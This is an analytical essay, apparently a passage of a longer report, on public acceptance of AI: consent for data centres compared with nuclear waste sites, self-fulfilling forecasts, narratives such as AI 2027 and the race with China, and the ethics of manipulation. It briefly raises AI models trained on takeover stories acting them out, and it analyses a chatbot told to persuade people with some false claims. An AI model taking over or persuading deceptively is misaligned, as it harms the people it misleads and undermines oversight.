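A Finnish law of 1987 bars the government from approving a nuclear waste repository unless the host municipality agrees. The council of Eurajoki, on the west coast, voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, and parliament ratified the decision 159 to 3 the next year. In Sweden, protesters stopped test drilling in the 1980s, and in 1992 the industry's waste company, SKB, began asking for volunteers instead. Residents of two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums, and SKB left. It eventually chose a site in Östhammar, where the council agreed in 2020 and the national government approved the project in 2022. Swedish law allows the government to override a refusal in exceptional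 cases, so SKB's willingness to leave was probably as important as the formal veto.

In the United States, Congress first had officials consider several sites for burying nuclear waste, then in 1987 ordered them to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada had a right to object, but Congress could overrule it, and did so in 2002. The state kept fighting the project in court. Nevada senator Harry Reid became Senate majority leader in 2007, and the Obama administration abandoned the project after the government had spent about $15 billion.

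Money played a part in all three countries. Eurajoki got help with a new home for the elderly. In Sweden, SKB's owners agreed to invest up to two billion kronor in the two finalist municipalities. Three-quarters of it was to go to Oskarshamn, the one not chosen, so the money can hardly have been a bribe to accept the repository. Nevada refused an offer of $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, that required the state to give up its right to object. In a survey of Nevadans by Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling, tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly increase support.

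However, a veto may not have changed many minds. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, and many residents worked in them, while Storuman and Malå had none. Nevada had none either, and might have refused under any procedure. The Swedish process mostly found a community that was already willing rather than persuading an unwilling one. It also took 30 years, and AI companies want data centres in two or three.

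### The collapse in support for data centres

Data centres have quickly gone from obscurity to deep unpopularity. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, covers Virginia, which has hundreds of them. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers American voters nationally. The Wisconsin figures come from Marquette University's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests* (2026) and, for July, from The Daily Reporter (2026). The last row comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

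| Who answered | What they said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia voters | Comfortable with a new one in their community | 69% (2023) | 35% (March 2026) |
| US voters | Support building them across the country | 65% (March 2025) | 36% (April 2026) |
| Wisconsin voters | Costs outweigh benefits | 55% (October 2025) | 76% (July 2026) |
| US adults | Oppose new ones in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

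The director of the Marquette poll called the change in Wisconsin one of the most sudden in the poll's 14 years. Most of the early shift came from Democrats and independents. Between October and February, the share of Democrats who thought the costs were greater rose from 56% to 85%, while Republican opinion hardly changed.

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. The level of opposition to data centres depends on the question. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports 46% opposed and 26% in support, but data centres were still the least favoured of the ten kinds of development in that survey.

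Polls offer little evidence that fear of AI explains the opposition to data centres, although Alberto (2026), in *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data*, interprets them as the physical form of an abstract anxiety about the technology. When Change Research left AI out of the question and described buildings that store information and process data, national support rose only from 35% to 37%. In the Annenberg surveys, opinion of AI held steady while local opposition rose. Heavy AI users were much less gloomy about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but nearly as many opposed a data centre nearby (60%, compared with 64%). Getting more people to use AI is therefore unlikely to make data centres welcome.

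The objections people give are mostly local. Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned quality of life. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans from November 2025, before much of the decline. The effect people expected a large facility to have on their community's quality of life was nearly three times as closely tied to their support as any other factor, including electricity prices. That result is a little less informative than it sounds, because saying a facility would make local life worse is close to saying that you oppose it.

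Polling in Loudoun County, Virginia, is weaker evidence for the deficit model than it first seems. Data centres pay so much tax there that the county has lowered property taxes by 30% over the past decade, yet 51% of county voters in a *Washington Post*-Schar School poll said data centres were making their tax bills worse. Some of them are probably mistaken, but bills may still have risen, because a bill depends on the value of the house as well as the tax rate. If the rate fell by 30% while a home's value rose by half, its owner would pay 5% more than before. That owner might well be paying even more without the data centres, but the bill doesn't show that.

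### What companies have offered

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, to replace more water than it used, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. Other companies have made similar offers to particular communities. In Pennsylvania, Amazon has committed $300 million over five years to lower electricity costs for customers of two utilities, according to Times Leader's *DEP secures legal agreements with data center developers* (2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, Amazon would pay up to $36.5 million for water and sewer works and $3 million for roads, according to WCPO's *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*. Digital Realty has offered every household in De Soto, Kansas, $1,000 in utility and property tax credits for ten years, according to CBS News' *Data center developer offers Kansas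 town residents $1,000 each for 10 years*.

Some of the gifts are unrelated to the harm that residents fear. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) lists a $15 million animal shelter in Texas, $50,000 bonuses for teachers in Louisiana, and $10 million towards a recreation centre in Saline, Michigan, which will have a waterfall and a lazy river.

Measures that prevent harm may work quite differently from gifts that make up for it. A developer who builds a new power source removes a reason to object. People offered a lazy river still have that reason, and may also wonder what the developer wants in return. But even a real improvement won't satisfy someone who objects to the site itself. Todd Barstow, who lives next to the planned campus in Wilmington, said the water and road works had not changed his main concern: "It's really about where it's at."

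The largest test of payments to individuals is in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. In June 2026 the developer NorthPoint wrote to every household promising $10,000 if the authorities approved the first of up to 15 buildings. About 4,500 households are eligible, so the payments would total about $45 million. The median household in the township earns about $60,000 a year. TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) reports that some residents were interested but many called it a bribe. Ed Parks, who lives beside the site, thought the offer was meant to divide people like him from those who live a few miles away and would get the same cheque. Others doubted that the money would come, including AnnMarie Parks, who told Lieberman and Dalton in *A $10,000 Bribe to Build a Data Center* that she would love to have $10,000 but didn't believe the promises.

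No one has published a before-and-after poll of Hazle, but the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked Americans nationwide a similar question. Researchers asked the 2,642 respondents who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate, paid to all residents, would make them support it. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. If these answers are taken at face value, a $10,000 rebate would win over half of the non-supporters and raise support from about 18% to 59%. In a county of median size, it would cost $240 million.

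The two surveys measured different things, so this result need not contradict the Swiss one. Crowding-out happens among people who would have said yes without payment, but the American researchers asked only the others about money, so they measured the support an offer might gain and not the support it might lose. Payment may still do better for data centres than it did for Swiss nuclear waste, mostly because there is less support to lose when four-fifths of the public does not support a project than there was in Wolfenschiessen, where half had been willing.

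### Where money or a vote changed the outcome

The clearest case of a successful offer is Olyphant, a small borough in Pennsylvania. In November 2026 its council voted 5 to 2 to accept a $101 million benefits agreement for a campus of seven data centres. One resident after another had asked the council to reject it at the three-hour meeting. One reminded the council that most of its members had said they personally didn't want data centres in town.

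The developer, ERCOR, had sued the borough for a permit, and the vote also settled that lawsuit. The borough's lawyer argued that if Olyphant lost in court, it would get the data centres with no restrictions. By settling, the council gave up the public hearings at which residents could have questioned the company's experts, as WVIA's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (2026) explains.

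Hazle, in the same part of the state, received a larger offer, $165 million including money for police and other services. NorthPoint made the offer after Hazle had refused the project and a county court had upheld the refusal. The township has not reversed its decision, and NorthPoint's appeal is pending, according to IBTimes UK's *Pennsylvania AI Data Centre Firm Offers Eligible Households $10,000 if Project Opens*. The two cases suggest, but can't prove, that fear of losing in court influenced Olyphant's council at least as much as the money did.

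Urbana, Ohio, faced both pressures. The developer Thor Equities was suing the city and offered $50 million to settle, and the city could owe more than $100 million if it refused and lost. Its council put off a decision three times. On 3 November residents voted to ban data centres above 7.5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a large AI campus uses, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026). WHIO-TV's *Voters decide to ban data centers, recall Urbana mayor* (2026) reports that they also recalled the mayor. A council has to worry about what losing a lawsuit would do to the city's budget, which voters can more easily ignore. That may be why Olyphant's council said yes when faced with a similar mixture of money and threats, while Urbana's voters said no.

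Urbana's measure was one of at least 45 local measures about data centres that Americans voted on that day, and nearly all the restrictions passed. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of voters rejected a measure to slow industrial development, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026). The result is weak evidence that Harwood had come to like data centres, because voters had other reasons to reject the measure. Construction of a data centre there had begun more than a year earlier, and a councilman warned that if the measure passed, the company might try to remove its site from the city limits, which would have left residents with the building next door but without its taxes. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure, and even the man who proposed it said he would have voted no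 on the wording the town put on the ballot.

These votes overstate how hostile American towns are in general, because opponents choose where to collect signatures and towns where nobody minds hold no referendum. In 2026, the elected supervisors of Falls and Kline townships in Pennsylvania unanimously approved Amazon's plans.

Many of the bans may also be too late to stop the projects that provoked them. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, passed one a year after the city approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta, and the city says it doesn't know whether the ban applies to that project. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, passed a 25-megawatt limit by about 80% to 20%, but the developer Prologis said the result "does not affect our project", according to WCPO's *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* (2026).

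Opposition to data centres is more effective before construction starts. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that a developer in Monterey Park, California, withdrew its plan amid protests and that voters then banned data centres, although the project would have brought the city about $5 million a year in tax. Halper and colleagues cite a count by the research firm 10a Labs of at least 48 projects blocked or delayed in 2025.

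Pennsylvania has come closest to the Finnish arrangement. Under an order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August 2026, the state's environment department won't consider permits for a data centre until the developer has all the local approvals it needs. Amazon and QTS, the first companies to sign agreements under the order, will pay $25,000 a day for any violation, which partly answers residents who doubt that companies keep their promises. But the order stops short of requiring local consent. ERCOR argued in court that Olyphant's zoning rules already entitled it to build, and a township that refuses a project can expect a similar lawsuit, whereas Eurajoki's council could have stopped the project by voting against it.

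## Forecasts that change the response they predict

Olyphant's council might have kept fighting its data centres if it had expected to win in court. Steering a society differs from steering a machine mainly because people hear predictions about themselves and act on them.

People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or fail. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a sound bank collapses because its customers hear that it will and withdraw their money. A warning of a traffic jam can prevent the jam by sending drivers onto other roads. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the reverse "hermits". Election polls may affect both sorts. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues write in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting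 Voting Intentions* that some voters may move towards the leading party and others towards the one that is behind.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because the public's reaction could falsify them. Two papers from 1954 showed that this was too pessimistic, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance. Herbert Simon's paper was about election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, was about market prices.

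### A forecast that comes true once published

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast *f* of the share of people who will oppose AI, and the share who actually oppose it after hearing the forecast is

a(f) = 0.4 + 0.3f.

If the pollster publishes 40%, 52% of people will oppose AI, so the forecast will be wrong. Publishing 52% will also be wrong, because opposition will rise to about 56%. A forecast f is right only if f = 0.4 + 0.3f, which gives f = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If the pollster publishes 57%, about 57% of people will oppose AI.

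There is usually a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Their reaction can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the forecast level of opposition along the bottom and the actual level up the side. A forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because the two levels are equal there. Opposition can't be less than 0% or more than 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once. The reasoning also holds when a forecast of high opposition reduces opposition. For example, if a forecast of f leads to opposition of 0.8 − 0.5f, the correct forecast is about 53%.

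A correct forecast can be impossible if people's reactions to it jump at some threshold. Suppose 60% of people oppose AI when the forecast for opposition is below 50%, but only 40% do when it is 50% or more, perhaps because AI's supporters campaign only when they think they are losing. No single forecast is then correct. A pollster who flipped a coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9% and 50% would be right on average, but about ten points off each time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses randomness like this to prove that accurate forecasting, in this average sense, is possible even when reactions jump.

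### When several forecasts would come true

Now suppose that 20% of people always oppose AI, 20% never do, and the other 60% tend to take whichever side they expect to be more popular. An S-shaped curve describes this:

a(f) = 0.2 + 0.6 × f³ / (f³ + (1 − f)³).

| Published forecast of opposition | Share who then oppose AI |
|---|---|
| 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 79% | 79% |

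Forecasts of 21%, 50% and 79% are all correct here, but the 50% forecast is unstable. If the pollster publishes 51%, about 52% oppose AI, and if each new forecast repeats the last result, opposition climbs to 79%. Small errors around 21% or 79% shrink with each new forecast.

If everyone believed a pollster, the pollster could therefore publish either 21% or 79% and be right. Since both forecasts would be accurate, the pollster's choice between them would determine what the public thinks.

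Perdomo shows that accurate forecasts can also be nearly worthless. Suppose that predicting a 50% chance of an event made its probability 50%, while a confident prediction came true. Someone who always predicted 50% would have a perfect record, because half the events would happen, but these forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which events would happen.

### What the forecaster would have to know

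To find the correct number, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the public's whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera finds that belief matters most when nearly everyone is a tracker. In the S-shaped example, a public that expects 21% opposition won't move towards 79% until it expects more than 50%, so an obscure think tank that published 79% would be wrong because too few people would believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, adds that in an uncertain market a correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

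Perdomo's forecaster can start without knowing how people will react to a forecast, and learn this by publishing forecasts, observing the results and adjusting. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many rounds. This method might suit a monthly poll if people reacted the same way each month, but a society goes through the arrival of transformative AI only once.

Rivals also publish forecasts. Suppose a rival in the first example publishes 20% and people believe the average of the two numbers. The pollster's correct forecast then falls from 57% to 51%, and it changes again whenever the rival publishes a new number. So probably nobody can choose society's response to AI from a list. But a forecast can move people without being exactly right, and some influential claims about AI are forecasts of this kind.

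### Claims that AI is inevitable

When a company promises a technology, the promise can attract the money, talent and legitimacy that make it more likely to come true. Sociologists of expectations study this process, as *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) explains. Sheila Jasanoff's related term "sociotechnical imaginaries" means shared pictures of a desirable future that institutions adopt and that guide policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* describes an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach think such pictures reinforce themselves, since governments need a return on what they have invested and have to deliver what they have promised.

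The clearest precedent is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recount how the American chip industry then built its technology roadmaps around the trend. Each firm tried to keep up because it expected its rivals to, and Moore himself called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". But the trend also depended on what physics allowed, and a roadmap for doubling the speed of aircraft every two years would have failed even if airlines had adopted it.

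The evidence on AI is weaker. Policy documents show what governments wrote, but we don't know what they would have spent if they had thought AI avoidable. Claims of inevitability could plausibly discourage opponents, since few people join a campaign they expect to lose. But American towns voted to restrict data centres in November 2026, so these claims don't discourage everyone.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that people who fear extinction, people who want faster AI development and critics of AI's present harms all treat the technology's course as settled, which narrows the choice of policies. They examined only one text from each group, and two of the three fit the argument badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Both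 demands make little sense unless people can change AI's course.

### Claims of a race with China

Suppose that the United States and China would each race to build superintelligence only if they expected the other to. Then, as with the forecasts of 79% and 21%, either "both will race" or "neither will race" could come true if both countries believed it. If American officials say often enough that China is racing, China may conclude that the United States is about to race, and start racing itself.

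*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of this and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar view, that the real race is mostly between American companies.

American politicians cite the race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, argues that speakers tied AI so closely to American values that they left little room for criticism.

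But rivalry with China has also led to proposals for more regulation. In a House hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), a committee member cites China's use of American technology as the reason for introducing the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI chips. Talk of a race seems to favour rules aimed at China over rules aimed at American developers.

Politicians may not be motivated by the reasons they give. A senator who already dislikes regulation, for example, will find China a convenient argument. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes reporters who said that President Biden's senior officials were even blunter about China in private and put beating it above every other concern. That suggests the officials believed what they said. It doesn't show that the story created the rivalry, which also has roots in trade and Taiwan. If either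 government would race whatever the other did, the story would make little difference.

The American public seems to have accepted the claim but not the conclusion politicians draw from it. Most people want the US to develop AI faster than China, but they choose safety when a poll makes them pick between speed and safety.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast of disaster, reached the vice-president. It describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research in 2027 and soon has AI far beyond human ability. In one ending, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030; in the other, development slows and things go better. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and Kokotajlo and colleagues presented it as their best guess, "not a recommendation".

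Critics replied that the story made doom seem inevitable and hid the points at which people could intervene. In the interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Jasmine Sun also asked whether AI models trained on the story might act it out. Kokotajlo answered that if a company's AI would take over because of something it had read, the company shouldn't trust that AI even after removing the story from its training data. That is a good answer about who would be to blame, but it leaves open whether such stories raise the risk. On the charge of false certainty, Kokotajlo said that events were extremely unlikely to follow the story exactly, and that more scenarios by other people would help. A contest to find such scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of them poor.

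In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat, speaking of *AI 2027*, "I actually read the paper." Asked whether the US could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as a sign that readers understood *AI 2027* as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. One interview is weak evidence for that, and Vance would almost certainly have worried about China without reading the story. It may even have helped make a pause seem conceivable.

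Its effect on public opinion is just as unclear. It came out in April 2025, the same spring that YouGov recorded a rise in fear of extinction, but most Americans have probably never heard of it.

The forecast has changed considerably. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues had pushed back their dates to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and about 2034 for superintelligence. By November 2026, Kokotajlo told Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he again thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. A reader who acted on the January dates would have planned for much slower progress than the November forecast implied.

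A warning can also defeat itself. If people respond by making AI safe, the disaster never comes and the warning looks like a false alarm. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen under different policies. Such a forecast, like "If companies keep racing, they will probably lose control", could still be true if the companies stopped. The two endings of *AI 2027* are rough conditional forecasts.

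Its successor, *AI 2040*, openly recommends that the US and China agree to slow down and let each other verify that they have. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that he possibly regretted having nothing important happen in the story until the two countries make a deal. He thinks that it is more realistic for the US to pass serious rules of its own first, and that this would make a deal more likely. A reader could easily conclude that Congress has to wait for Beijing, and Congress would wait if enough of its members believed that.

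### Do stories matter more than chips and money?

A sceptic could reply that computing power, money and national rivalry drive events, and that stories mostly describe them. This is right for some questions, such as whether a larger model writes better code. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone predicted, so the curve that relates forecast to outcome is nearly flat. Sarma and colleagues attribute trends in computing power to the economics of hardware. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a story couldn't produce that speedup without the chips.

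But somebody has to pay for the chips years before anyone knows what they will earn. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the sociologist Jens Beckert's idea of "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that investors treat as fact when they can't calculate the odds. On this view, a story can raise the money that the sceptic says matters more than stories. Investors eventually look at revenue, though, so optimism might get a data centre built several years earlier but probably couldn't sustain funding for a product that nobody wanted.

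Forecasts should matter most where people watch one another, as investors and rival governments do. Even Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, seems to accept this about China. Erdil gives an explosion of superhuman AI before 2029 only about a 20% chance, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Yet in their conversation with Patel, both thought the US should stop antagonising China if the world is going to need a treaty on superintelligence. That advice makes sense only if what Americans say about the race can change how China acts.

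## When shaping opinion is manipulation, and what public deliberation offers instead

A pollster who can choose between two forecasts, either of which would come true if published, can move public opinion a long way without publishing anything false. This looks like manipulation, but it is hard to say why. Philosophers generally distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but disagree about what makes it different.

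### What makes influence manipulative

One popular idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people imagine, since it would make someone buy a drink without thinking about it. But hardly any political campaign works like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips and nagging don't completely bypass reason, so a strict version of the idea wouldn't count them as manipulation. A looser version, in which any non-rational influence counts, would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview.

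Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits a lot of online advertising, and it allows for manipulation that uses only true information. A teenager who openly nags for a phone is the obvious counterexample. Defenders can reply that parents who see what the teenager is doing still make up their own minds, so nagging isn't manipulation. This reply is consistent, but most people would call a blatant guilt trip manipulative.

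Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago fits this description well, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Peer pressure is harder to describe as trickery, because teenagers who tell a friend they will think less of him if he doesn't smoke may be telling the truth.

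Peer pressure is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. But Iago then becomes the counterexample, since he can mislead Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

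In 2025 Noggle tried to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this account, tricks lead people to mistaken beliefs or feelings, and pressure leads them to act against their better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because someone who gives in to a friend's emotional blackmail may have correctly judged that the friendship matters more than the argument, and the friend has still manipulated them.

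The legal scholar Cass Sunstein leaves more room for judgement by treating manipulation as a matter of degree. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he calls influence manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Suppose officials warn people that a bad habit will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise only from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. The warning is accurate, but Sunstein considers it mildly manipulative because officials chose the wording that would frighten people most.

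The definition depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, and Sunstein admits a possible counterexample. People don't normally deliberate about which foods they find attractive, and don't need to. If someone uses vivid pictures to put a friend off a favourite food, that may be manipulation even though the friend had no reason to deliberate. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) instead refers to influence that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective choice, but that wording is arguably just as open to interpretation.

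### Would it still work if people knew?

A simpler test is to imagine telling people exactly how someone is trying to influence them, and why. If the attempt would then fail, something is probably wrong with it. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with being made public. The pollster with two accurate forecasts does badly on this test. If people learned that a forecast of 21% opposition to AI would have been just as accurate as the published 79%, they would have much less reason to expect 79%, and that forecast might no longer come true.

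The test can reject just actions and pass unjust ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on the mafia, which isn't unjust but would fail if the police announced the date. A tyrant with irresistible power, however, can announce that he will execute rebels, and the threat will work just as well. Kant meant the test only as a way to detect injustice, so passing it doesn't make an action right. Hansen and Jespersen similarly argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a government's nudge isn't necessarily acceptable just because the government could defend it in public. A nudge is a small change to how people encounter a choice, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria.

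Some influence survives disclosure. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. But the label disclosed only who wrote the message. A full test would also tell readers that somebody had chosen the message to change their minds, and how.

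### Four attempts to influence opinion on AI

A lobby group might secretly pay an influencer to post praise of AI. A scientist might give a sincere and frightening warning that AI could kill everyone. An AI company might run an advertisement showing a happy family planning dinner with a chatbot. An operator might tell its chatbot to change people's minds about AI regulation, and the chatbot might make dozens of claims, some of them false. None of these is pressure, because nobody penalizes people for disagreeing.

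| | Is the influence hidden? | Is it trickery? | Does it engage people's deliberation? | Would it work if people knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly paid post | Yes | Yes, about the influencer's motive | Not enough | Probably less well |
| Frightening warning | No | Only if the fear is excessive | Depends on the details given | Yes |
| Reassuring advertisement | Mostly not | Only if the reassurance is excessive | Very little | Mostly |
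| Persuasive chatbot | Yes, if users don't know its instructions | In effect, but perhaps not in intent | Yes, but users can't check every claim | Partly |

The paid post is the easiest to judge. Even if every sentence in it is true, readers think they are hearing from a fan rather than a sponsor. Sponsors could easily fix this by labelling the post, so those who don't label it have little excuse.

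The warning and the advertisement are harder to judge. Both appeal to people's feelings, so they should be held to the same standard. If all emotional appeals are manipulative, both are. On Noggle's 1996 view, it depends on whether the speaker thinks the emotion is appropriate. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may then frighten people without manipulating them, and a company that sincerely believes its product is safe may reassure them. A campaigner who privately puts the chance at 1% but exaggerates it in public would be manipulating people. So would a company that ran reassuring advertisements while its executives thought AI development was dangerously fast.

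Other philosophers judge an emotional appeal by whether the emotion is in fact appropriate, whatever the speaker believes. That standard is little help here, because the two sides disagree about how frightened people ought to be of AI. Each would accuse the other of manipulation, and nobody could settle the dispute without first settling how dangerous AI is.

Sunstein's approach is more useful because it depends on details that people can check. "This model doubles the risk of catastrophe" is a poor warning unless people are also told what the risk was before. Sunstein is fairly tolerant of advertising, since everyone knows that a car company wants to sell cars. He thinks manipulation is more objectionable when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and succeeds in bypassing people's judgement. By that standard, companies are more open to criticism than worried scientists, though campaign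 groups also raise money by frightening people.

Philosophers would probably disagree most about the chatbot. It gives people arguments and evidence, as rational persuasion should. But in experiments, the most persuasive chatbots made far more claims than anyone could check in a short conversation, and people were bad at spotting the false ones. If the operator didn't intend any of the falsehoods, Noggle's 1996 definition doesn't clearly apply.

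The philosopher Michael Klenk's account seems to fit better. According to Klenk, manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows people real reasons to think or act as the manipulators want. An operator who instructs a chatbot to be persuasive and never checks its claims is negligent in this way. The operator could check the claims without weakening the campaign much, since false claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. Telling people about the chatbot's purpose might weaken the campaign more, because a general warning beforehand gave people some protection.

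### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

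The ban covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so a company can't escape it just by saying it meant no harm. In that respect, the law is closer to Klenk's view than to Noggle's early view.

Most of what people do to influence opinion on AI falls outside Article 5. A person who writes a secretly paid post or a frightening warning isn't using an AI system to manipulate anyone, though other laws may require the paid post to be labelled. The Act's introductory text says that ordinary advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation if it complies with the law. The chatbot comes closest to what Article 5 bans, but a prosecutor would have to show significant harm, and it is hard to identify the harm in someone becoming ten points more favourable to AI. The Act treats systems intended to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, which brings duties such as human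 oversight but not a ban. A chatbot that argues about AI policy without trying to affect a vote might not be subject to even those duties.

### Should safety advocates say everything they think?

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. It is surely acceptable for an interrogator to trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Some people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe could see their own position as similar, and conclude that they are justified in simplifying their message or keeping quiet about their more alarming views if that wins support for regulation.

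The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this temptation in 1989. He said that scientists who want public support have to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts, and that each has to balance being effective with being honest. He added that he hoped this meant being both, which his critics often left out when they quoted him. AI campaigners can also be tempted to leave out the scary scenario. Messages about jobs and children appeal to Americans more than messages about extinction, so a campaigner who mainly fears extinction has a reason not to mention it.

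Everyone has to leave something out, so a campaigner who sincerely worries about both jobs and extinction can talk only about jobs without deceiving anyone. The campaigner becomes deceptive by denying the worry about extinction, or by supporting a law for one reason while letting people think it is for another. A legislator who has staked a career on the bill could be the first to discover the deception.

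Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, defended concealment, arguing that an action might be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. He also thought this doctrine should stay fairly secret, since people who learned of it would stop trusting those who held it. His doctrine is therefore a poor guide for AI safety advocates, who often discuss their strategy on internet forums that any opponent can read.

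In December 2020 Anthony Fauci, the leading US government adviser on COVID-19, told *The New York Times* that he had gradually raised his public estimate of how many Americans would need to be immune to stop the virus. He had done so partly because of new science and partly because polls showed that more people were willing to be vaccinated. His motive was good and the true figure was uncertain, but opponents could say that his numbers depended on what he thought people were ready to hear. An advocate who gives a 10% chance of extinction needs to avoid that suspicion, because nobody can check the figure and the public has to take it on trust.

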